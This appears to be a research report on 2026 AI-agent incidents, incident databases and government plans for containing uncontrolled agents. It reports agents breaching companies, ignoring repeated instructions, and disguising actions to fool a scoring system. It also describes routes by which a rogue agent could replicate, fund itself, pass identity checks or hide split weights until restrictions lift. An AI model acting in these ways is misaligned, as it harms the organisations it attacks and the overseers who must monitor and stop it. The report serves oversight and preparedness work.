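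The employee could change the agent's permissions, but the person who sent the message could not. Signal protected its users by blocking screenshots of the app, which works without identifying the agent or asking Meta for help. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, described this defence as incomplete because agents might get the messages in other ways. It presumably also inconveniences people who want screenshots for their own use.

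Two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to reach apps on employees' accounts at NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents. One employee told the bot four times not to act on its own, but it tried again the next morning. It got no data because the company's access controls blocked it.

### An attack with a person behind it

Cases in which a person sends an agent to attack a company are a useful comparison, because that person won't cooperate with the victim. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was attacked this way in autumn 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that the attacker was trying to access other developers' AI models. At its peak, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes.

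Perplexity's own AI agent detected the probing and alerted the security team, but ordinary access controls had blocked every attempt. These controls worked because they didn't depend on recognising the attacker. Banning accounts and addresses one by one would have achieved little, since the attacker used more than 40 email accounts and about 290 IP addresses.

While the attack was under way, Perplexity traced it to a server that the attacker had left open to the public. Files on the server showed that the agent had also broken into two other companies, and Perplexity warned them. At one, the agent had gained control of a customer's workspace. At the other, it had kept a foothold for 15 hours and collected stored passwords. Perplexity's successful defence therefore helped both companies with their remedies, but only because the attacker had carelessly left the server open.

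In October, AI agents reportedly took less than 12 hours to get into the business systems of Anthropic, an AI developer, through another company's software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

### What the victims could do alone

| Affected party | Who noticed first | How it learned where the agent came from | Could it stop the agent alone? |
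|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It compared cancelled credentials with OpenAI | Only on its own servers |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI's email | Not without noticing it |
| Meta employee | The employee | It was the employee's own agent | Probably, by changing its permissions |
| Perplexity | Perplexity | It traced the attack to a server | It blocked every attempt, but couldn't protect other targets |

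Hugging Face and Perplexity could defend themselves before they knew who was responsible, but both have security teams and AI tools that many organisations lack. The Australian government has plenty of money and expertise but still missed an intrusion into a minor system that few people had reason to watch. An agent looking for obscure information may be especially likely to reach such systems.

Identification depended on the operator's help in the OpenAI cases and on the attacker's mistake in the Perplexity case. Agent identifiers might have shortened the search for OpenAI if they had stayed attached to the agents' traffic after it passed through other people's accounts and servers. They would have helped less in the Medicare case, because nobody was searching.

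### Inquiries and compensation

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was involved. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

The Australian government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with its signals intelligence agency. The taskforce will consider whether OpenAI committed an offence and whether the law is suited to AI agents, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A parliamentary committee also questioned OpenAI, which had by then confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. OpenAI accepted that its response had fallen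 short and publicly apologised to Australians.

In the United States, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued on 16 November, a month after its subpoena. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state says OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, deceived the public about its safeguards, and refused to give investigators full information. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

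California wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents alleged in the complaint as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than OpenAI says it was spending each day on its search for past incidents, so it would hardly deter a company of that size. A court could reach a much larger figure by counting violations differently, for example by treating every misleading statement as a separate violation. The state's other demands may matter more. It wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and restore money that people and organisations lost. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, but the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says those suits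 concern its chatbot's effects on users.

None of this had compensated the victims when California sued. The case was still at the allegation stage, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out, and OpenAI's account of its response to the July attack mentions repairs, pauses and new safeguards but no payment to Hugging Face. Even a successful claim might not cover every loss. Hugging Face can put a price on staff time and new servers more easily than on its users' lost confidence, and the Medicare breach may have cost the government little apart from the investigation.

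### Who writes the case reports

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies responsible for them. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its agents' messages and admitting that it missed warnings. But it also chose what the outside investigators would examine, asking them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

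Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The report is good evidence of what the agents did that week. It doesn't cover the earlier training, the later attack on OpenAI's network or the planned repairs, so it can't confirm OpenAI's explanation of why the model behaved this way or whether the new safeguards will work.

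The agents had also altered some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, the agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. They were apparently trying to fool the scoring system, but the altered records can mislead human investigators just as well.

METR wants independent investigations to establish whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says such an investigation could take weeks or months. A quicker, narrower investigation could publish the basic facts first.

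Better investigations wouldn't reveal how often agents cause harm, because developers with large monitoring budgets are likely to find more cases than those that never look. Reports can also be mistaken. When computer failures hit the US aviation regulator, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft in November, the Homeland Security secretary said that a contact suspected superintelligence was the cause. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

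The cases are also a poor guide to an agent that nobody controls. OpenAI and Anthropic could examine their agents' records, end their runs and contact the people affected. The attacker in the Perplexity case would not do these things voluntarily, but a person could still switch that agent off.

### Engineering failure or early loss of control

One interpretation of these incidents is that developers ran powerful software carelessly. OpenAI set tasks that its agents couldn't complete, left its monitors off and overlooked warnings from May. Anthropic connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If so, familiar solutions could help, such as sealed test environments, clearer responsibilities and liability for companies that neglect them.

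The other interpretation is that the incidents were an early form of losing control of AI. The agents in July knew that they were exceeding their task, organised themselves and tried to hide what they had done from the scoring system. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators agrees in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which builds such models, went further in September, writing that a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. The July attack doesn't come close to establishing that forecast. Most of the agents' activity was aimed at a test score, and the activity fell when their runs ended.

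The two interpretations are compatible. OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked anyone. The Medicare case is especially hard to explain by engineering alone, because the agent had an ordinary research question and the portal had denied it access. Better engineering could have kept it out, but a well-behaved agent would have looked elsewhere or reported that it couldn't find the answer.

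The disagreement matters most for how long society can rely on operators to intervene. If these were mainly engineering failures, careful laboratories should have fewer as they improve their tests. But OpenAI expects other models, including downloadable ones, to reach similar abilities soon. The next time 700 agents reach another company, their operator may keep no logs or may not want to stop them.

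## Incident counts and surveys

Published collections of incidents involving AI agents contain between 30 and several hundred entries. Developers may know of many more. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases, some of which are ordinary internal tests. None of these numbers measures how often agents cause harm, but the better collections help show what kinds of harm occur and how long they take to become known.

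### What the collections include

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is the smallest. ITWeb reports that it has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted databases, financial transactions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. Manifold Security, a company that specialises in AI security, keeps a ledger of harmful actions that an agent's operator didn't intend. It had 59 entries on 30 October 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

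The AI Incident Database covers all kinds of AI. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) explains that the database accepts both harms and near harms, and that its editors review submissions before adding them. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched this database and a similar one, AIAAIC, for failures in interactions between people and agents. They found 695, but they define agents broadly enough to include companion chatbots and a Tesla that crashed on Autopilot in 2016.

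Two newer collections focus on agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry of 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation from it. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. The Orca AI Incident Archive, also from the AI industry, had 354 entries in September 2026, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026).

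| Collection | Entries | What counts as an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna database | 30 | An incident involving an autonomous agent |
| Manifold's ledger | 59 | A publicly reported harmful action that the operator didn't intend |
| Orca archive | 354 | An incident, security flaw, threat report, piece of research or policy development |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 | Harm, an attempted attack, a security flaw or a demonstration |
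| Failures between people and agents | 695 | A case from either general database, including some chatbots |
| AI Incident Database | 1,505 (June 2026) | Harm or near harm from any kind of AI |

The OECD's monitor is harder to compare with the others because it groups news articles into events and includes hazards, which might have led to harm, as well as incidents.

### Why the totals differ so widely

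Many entries in incident databases involve no harm. Of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, 285 are reported security flaws or attacks that researchers demonstrated. Only five of these involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. The Orca archive has 127 entries with confirmed harm, and 70 of the rest are about policy.

Collections also differ in what they count as one incident. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page groups 34 reports about one Chinese espionage campaign under a single incident number. The UK government-backed Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026. According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory counts any case with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour, including fairly minor rule-breaking. The OECD's monitor covers all the July incidents in a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control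 Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

A company's own search can find more cases than a public database. ITWeb reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents had uploaded users' images to outside platforms, more than the Vienna database has recorded in total.

Finally, every collection misses incidents that others find. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared entries with "agent" in the title and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with only six in both. AIAAIC therefore had six of the other database's 16, or 38%. If it had also found 38% of all such incidents, the total would be:

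20 ÷ 0.375 ≈ 53

The two lists together contain only 30 incidents. The true total could be higher than 53, because both databases rely on public reports and so miss the same unreported events. It could also be lower, since an incident may appear in both databases but have "agent" in only one of the titles.

The researchers' own search also missed cases. They checked 280 of the 2,775 entries it did not select and found 23 that belonged in their set. At that rate, the search missed about 230 cases, a third as many as it found.

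### Sorting incidents by origin

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful set of reports for sorting by origin. The researchers had AI agents check 253 reports against the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76 of the records, usually a number, a date or a model's name. Two of the reports contradicted their sources. One headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an agent, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that human error was the cause.

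They kept 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm in the real world. The others were demonstrations, developers' evaluations and attack campaigns described in threat reports. The causes they assigned to the 72 fit the three origins roughly as follows:

| Cause | Incidents | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database | 23 | Faulty delegation |
| The agent took a high-impact action with no confirmation or limit | 21 | Faulty delegation |
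| The agent left the scope of its task | 10 | Possibly a self-originated goal |
| The agent broke an explicit rule | 7 | Unclear |
| Other causes | 11 | Mixed, including two hijacked agents |

On this reading, faulty delegation accounts for 44 of the 72 incidents (61%), and self-originated goals for at most about a quarter. The true share of self-originated goals is probably lower, because an agent can break a rule while still trying to do its job.

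Only ten of the 72 incidents involved an attacker, but Wang, Alam and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent's owner was malicious, which is the most obvious kind of malicious use. Their count therefore doesn't show that malicious use is rare. The AI Incident Database includes cases with malicious owners and covers all kinds of AI. About half of its incidents were intentional, according to labels that a language model assigned for the MIT AI Risk Repository.

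The causes in the table are also uncertain. Two AI models chose them from summaries of the reports, and a third settled disagreements. When the third model labelled the 72 incidents again without seeing the earlier answers, it gave the same cause for only 55.

For most incidents, nobody outside the company can check the cause. IT Brew reports that companies fully disclosed the cause in 24% of the incidents in Manifold's ledger, or about 14 of 59. Companies disclosed the exact model and version in 12%, or about seven.

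*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting processes don't provide enough information to understand incidents with agents, and that users' prompts, for example, would help. For the $40,000 payment to the wrong account, the prompt might be the only way to tell whether a thief ordered the payment or a manager gave a vague instruction. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the two general databases also don't record how autonomous the agent was, whether anyone had to approve its actions, whether the harm was reversible or who suffered it. Without these details, it is hard to tell which adaptation would have helped.

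Researchers can still test whether a reported cause is plausible. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents as 108 offline simulations and ran agents with and without the reported cause. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the cause present, and in at most 1% without it. The harm itself occurred in 57 of the simulations at first, and in 96 after the researchers tried older models, gave agents more time and added details about the products. This is good evidence that the reported causes can produce such harm, but a simulation can't show what happened inside a particular company.

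### How long disclosure takes

The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days in Manifold's ledger. This figure combines the time the company took to notice with the time it then took to disclose the incident, so it doesn't show which delay was longer.

The real median is probably more than 70 days, because the ledger includes recent incidents only if they were disclosed quickly. For example, an incident that began on 15 September could be in the ledger on 30 October only if someone disclosed it within 45 days.

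Outsiders sometimes find an incident before the operator announces it. Euronews (2026) reports that researchers discovered OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki and posted there more than 18,000 times. The posts were public, which made the incident easier to find than one in which an agent quietly copies a file.

### Why a count is not a rate

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times agents did something as well as how many times it went wrong. Developers and hosting companies can count the runs on their own systems, but the public incident collections don't include these counts. Tests such as AISI's have a known number of runs, but their failure rates don't carry over to ordinary use.

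A trend in incident counts is easy to misread without the number of agent runs. Wang, Alam and colleagues found 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, so the monthly number rose about sevenfold. If agents also did seven times as much work, each task was no more dangerous than before. The increase could also have come from developers searching their old logs, or from journalists taking more interest after the attack on Hugging Face. Incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59.

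Voluntary disclosure makes open companies look worse than secretive ones. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 of the incidents come from recent Anthropic publications and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on what each company chose to publish, so they don't show whose agents misbehave more often. METR warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

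A single enthusiastic researcher can have a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues examined 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, and 24% involved real harm. Without the records from one security research website, which mostly demonstrates attacks, the figure was 31%. They treat such percentages as describing the collection, not the risk of using an agent. NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system has the same limitation, and NASA says its reports can't establish the total number of incidents or a reliable trend.

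Double counting is easier to correct. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Adding up different databases' totals would restore many of these duplicates. For example, the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both list the deletion of PocketOS's database.

### Surveys of organisations that run agents

Surveys could reveal incidents that never reach the press, but many surveys on agents come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. WanAware, which sells tools for monitoring computer systems, found that nine in ten IT leaders said they could root out rogue agents. Only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes, IT Brew reports. The respondents were assessing themselves, so both figures reflect confidence rather than ability, and WanAware benefits if the second figure worries its customers.

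CrowdStrike, which sells a shutdown tool, says the risky behaviour it detects is growing 2.5 times as fast among agents as among people. This could simply be because companies are adding agents faster than staff.

Forrester, a research company, has less direct interest in selling security tools than security vendors do. According to ITWeb, 49% of security decision-makers in Forrester's 2026 survey named agentic AI as a concern. The figure doesn't show how many of them have a list of their agents or could stop one.

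An official survey would be more convincing. The UK government runs an annual survey of cybersecurity breaches that samples businesses at random, and it could add questions about how many agents each business runs, who can stop them and when anyone last tried to. In a smaller study, researchers could check the answers by comparing a company's list of agents with its network logs and timing a practice shutdown on a Sunday.

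### What mandatory reporting would add

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those in critical infrastructure. The usual deadline is 15 days after a company learns of the incident. But the EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, July 2026), so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

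*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidelines for Article 73 for assuming that one system causes each incident. Its example is pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit agreement. No single station would have had an obvious incident to report.

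California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, normally within 15 days of discovery. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from January 2027. California's definition covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify.

These laws should reduce the bias from voluntary disclosure, at least for serious incidents at large companies. They could also give regulators details that companies leave out of public statements. But companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and a small firm whose agent pays the wrong supplier will rarely have to report it.

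An industry proposal could cover some of the smaller cases. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a plan by more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, that would require participating companies to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records of them. Companies could avoid these duties by not taking part. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* calls for near-miss reports that include the agent's task, the limit it crossed and how it was contained. Such reports would show which defences work, whereas most current collections focus on cases where defences failed.

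Regulators would also have to ask for the number of runs to calculate an incident rate. A developer could report how many runs last month had permission to make payments and how many of those made an unauthorised payment. The second number would include only the runs in which the developer detected such a payment, so the report would need to say what share of the runs the developer had monitored.

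## Planning studies and exercises for agents no one controls

In the 2026 incidents described above, someone could have switched the agents off, even if that person took days to realise it was necessary. Planners also have to consider an agent that nobody can switch off. It might have copied itself out of a developer's computers, or a criminal might have released it and discarded the means of stopping it. Incident records contain little evidence about such agents, so researchers have relied on capability tests, calculations and exercises with officials.

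### What an agent needs to keep running

An agent that uses a hosted model stops working when the host closes its account. To keep running after that, it needs its own copy of a model's weights. It can download the weights of an open model but would have to steal those of a closed one.

The agent also needs computers to run the model on, money to pay for them, and access to accounts and networks. Suppose that running one copy of a large model takes 16 specialised chips, which rent for $3 an hour each:

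16 × $3 × 24 = $1,152 a day

The agent would have to earn or steal that much every day, or use someone else's chips without the owner noticing. A smaller model would cost far less to run but would probably be worse at getting the money.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR examined these requirements and saw no decisive barrier to agents spreading on a large scale. It argued that future agents could fund themselves through fraud and spread across many small, hidden groups of computers, though it had not observed an agent doing this.

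AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests measure some of the skills that self-replication requires, such as obtaining computing power, separately and in controlled, simplified environments. AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

An agent's chance of replicating can differ widely from its success rate on separate tasks. If it had to complete five steps in a row, with an independent 60% chance at each, it would succeed only about 8% of the time. If it could try each step up to three times, its chance would rise to about 72%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a failed attempt alerts someone who could stop the agent from trying again.

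The 60% figure is also old, since the report covers models released up to October 2025. Newer evidence is available about breaking into computers, which is one way to get access. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that trend.

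Access alone doesn't make an agent self-sufficient. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had plenty of access, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers to run the model.

### Growth against removal

Defenders don't need to find every copy of a spreading agent at once, but they have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. A simple model illustrates how fast that is. Suppose the number of copies grows by a fraction *r* each day, and defenders then remove a fraction *d* of them:

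copies tomorrow = copies today × (1 + *r*) × (1 − *d*)

The number of copies falls only if (1 + *r*) × (1 − *d*) is less than 1, so *d* must exceed *r* ÷ (1 + *r*). If copies grow by 50% a day, defenders have to remove more than 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or a third, of them every day.

Small differences in the removal rate have large effects. Starting from 1,000 copies that grow by 50% a day:

| Removed each day | Daily change after removal | Copies after 30 days |
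|---|---|---|
| 20% | +20% | About 237,000 |
| 30% | +5% | About 4,300 |
| 40% | −10% | About 42 |
| 50% | −25% | Probably none |

Delay also makes containment take longer. If defenders do nothing for a week, the 1,000 copies become about 17,000, and removing 40% a day would then take another 27 days just to get back to 1,000. Stopping early is also a mistake, because 42 surviving copies could grow back to 1,000 in about eight days.

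These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *r* or *d* for an agent in the wild. Real growth would slow as the agent ran out of computers it could use. Removal would probably slow too, because defenders would find the badly hidden copies first. The model also counts only running copies, but an agent could leave its weights in storage for months.

Defenders can also try to reduce *r*. If they halved growth to 25% a day, they would need to remove only a fifth of the copies each day, so the 30% removal rate that failed in the table would succeed.

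### Identity checks by computing providers

One way to slow growth is to make it harder for an agent to rent computers. Cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The proposal was aimed mainly at foreign hackers and at governments that might train dangerous models, but identity checks could also stop an agent with no legal identity from renting computers.

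A provider could reserve the strictest checks for customers who want enough chips to run a large model. Most customers rent much less, so they would hardly notice. The provider could also recheck an account that suddenly rents many more chips, or several new accounts that pay from the same source.

Agents may learn to pass these checks. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* lists passing identity checks among the replication tasks at which models are improving. An agent could use a stolen passport or pay a person to open the account. It could also avoid the check by taking over the account of a customer who has already passed it, much as OpenAI's agent took over an application on Modal.

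Checks would work best as one of several obstacles, because they have the same gaps as laws requiring agents to register. But they would leave a record of who opened an account, which would also help trace a human criminal.

### Contain first, then neutralise

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) contains the most detailed recent plan for responding to an uncontrolled agent. It uses the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The attack on Hugging Face probably doesn't meet that definition, because it was too easy to end.

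If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless and the only option is prevention. For cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly, Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial from accidental loss of control. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. Accidental cases have structural causes, such as agents that interact too quickly for people to intervene, or institutions that are too dependent on AI to switch it off.

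He recommends different responses to accidental and adversarial cases because an adversary adapts. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers like those in financial markets, which act automatically and are easy to reset. A breaker that fails should disconnect systems by default. For adversarial cases, he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

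Both kinds of response have three classes of severity:

| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring; isolation of particular systems | Automatic shutdown; limits on how fast agents can act |
| 1 | Significant restrictions | Network shutdowns; denial of computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators |
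| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and production | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve them for cases where humanity is about to lose control permanently. He thinks automatic triggers are generally too risky for them because a false alarm would be catastrophic. He wants officials to be extremely confident before they act, but admits that they may not be able to become that confident quickly.

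Containment targets the infrastructure the agent depends on, such as data centres, networks and power, but doesn't have to destroy it. Neutralisation removes the agent and has to happen before anyone reconnects the infrastructure. Otherwise the agent can start spreading again, as the 42 surviving copies do in the growth model.

Gruetzemacher gives an example of how hard it could be to remove an agent permanently. An agent splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many people's home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects reports that governments are lifting their restrictions, it reassembles the agent. The agent might run very slowly, but it would have information about why its previous attempt had failed. The surest remedy would be to keep some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but he thinks governments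 are unlikely to do either.

### Making containment less harmful

Officials may hesitate to shut down a network if they expect the shutdown to kill people. Gruetzemacher therefore argues for building resilience to the harm that containment causes, for example by storing food and medicine and providing backup power.

A hypothetical calculation supports his point. Suppose that shutting down a country's networks for three days would cost $30 billion and would certainly prevent an attack that would cost $500 billion. On cost alone, the shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is more than 30 ÷ 500, or 6%. If better backups reduced the cost of the shutdown to $10 billion, it would be worthwhile at anything over 2%, so officials could act on weaker evidence. They would also do less damage if they were wrong.

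He also wants to make it harder for an agent to gain irreversible control. For example, robots could be designed to stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could have physical off switches that no hacker can bypass. Such measures also carry risks, since a terrorist or a hostile state would want to be able to stop every robot in a country.

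Gruetzemacher hopes that good preparation would deter an AI system from trying to take over. As with legal penalties, this works only if the system weighs its chances of failure and has something to lose. He points out that a system about to be replaced may take big risks anyway.

The framework has a serious gap at the start of an incident. It leaves out detection and verification, and doesn't cover how officials would tell an adversarial case from an accidental one, which they would need to do to choose between escalation and a circuit breaker. It also doesn't cover how countries would coordinate, although a distributed agent would almost certainly cross borders.

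The 2025 *Loss of Control Playbook* from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, starts at an earlier stage. It grades incidents by severity and duration, and includes cases too mild for Gruetzemacher's definition. It emphasises limits on where people deploy AI systems, what those systems can do there and what permissions they have. These limits are closer to ordinary avoidance, and an organisation can adopt them without deciding whether an AI system is an adversary. Gruetzemacher, who builds on Apollo's taxonomy, describes the playbook as thorough and more specific than earlier plans. The two approaches are largely complementary, since a government would need a containment plan only if companies' everyday permission limits failed.

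### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, assesses what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an extremely dangerous agent had spread around the world. It considers an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI, and concludes that none of them is likely to be reliable.

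A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without detonating a weapon.

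Each explosion would also produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The pulses might cripple the electricity grid and leave people less able to fight whatever remained of the agent.

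An internet shutdown could work in three ways:

- **Withdrawing routes:** the large networks that form the internet's backbone could stop announcing how to reach the addresses they serve. The US government would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and many are foreign.
- **Disabling domain names:** 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Shutting these servers down would stop most lookups after about a day, but an agent could use the numerical addresses directly.
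- **Disconnecting cables:** disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. It would leave satellites, private cables and many smaller connections.

None of these methods would remove the agent from computers it had already reached, and people would have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still help contain the agent. In the growth model, it could reduce *r* even if it left *d* unchanged.

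The specialised AI could be a "hunter/killer" that spreads from computer to computer and deletes the agent, or "digital vermin" that multiply and use up the computing power the agent needs. Vermeer thinks these ideas are more likely to work than the other two, but they are highly speculative. A hunter/killer might need as much freedom as the agent to keep up with it, and people could then lose control of both. It would have a clear advantage in computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the agent would have to steal what it used.

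These conclusions are narrow because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and anything that requires long coordination with other countries. His results are a reason to arrange that coordination in advance and to stop an agent before it has spread around the world, but they don't show that containing a less widespread agent is hopeless.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

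RAND has also tested how people might make decisions in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them senior enough to count as "principals", and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants played members of a committee advising the president.

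In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. They didn't communicate, and their motives were unknown.

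The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response | Relationship with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a crisis over Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks worldwide | Essential partner |

The participants considered these responses mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to help shut down networks, so a wrong guess in the first week could rule out the right response later.

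Attribution may take longer than a week. Even with OpenAI's help, Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until nine days after they first ran commands on its servers. If an agent had no operator, there would be nobody to provide that help.

The participants also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In every exercise they wanted to shut down vulnerable equipment, but doubted that the government could do it. The government would need to know what equipment companies had installed and which was most at risk, and it would need the manufacturers' cooperation.

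Participants had some disagreements that would be hard to settle during a crisis. Some thought the public might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. In one exercise, participants pointed out that they might be unable to trust the telephone network they would use to coordinate.

### What the exercise can show

The exercise is good evidence that these officials and analysts lacked plans they thought they would need. It also exposed a practical conflict between responses that might each look sensible in a separate document, and it did so before an attack, when such problems do much less harm.

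The exercise can't show how likely its scenario is, because Smith and colleagues chose the scenario in advance. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, partly because the scenario had already spread the agents around the world. The design also partly built in the importance of attribution, since the first half withheld the attacker's identity and asked participants to consider who it was. The finding that the responses were incompatible is more informative, because it came from the participants' own reasoning.

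The exercise also can't show that any of the proposed measures would work, because no network went down and no agent resisted. RAND also chose whom to invite and changed the scenario slightly between runs. Smith and colleagues planned further exercises that might give participants a way to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing the versions with and without this ability could show whether faster attribution changes people's decisions, but not whether it is technically possible.

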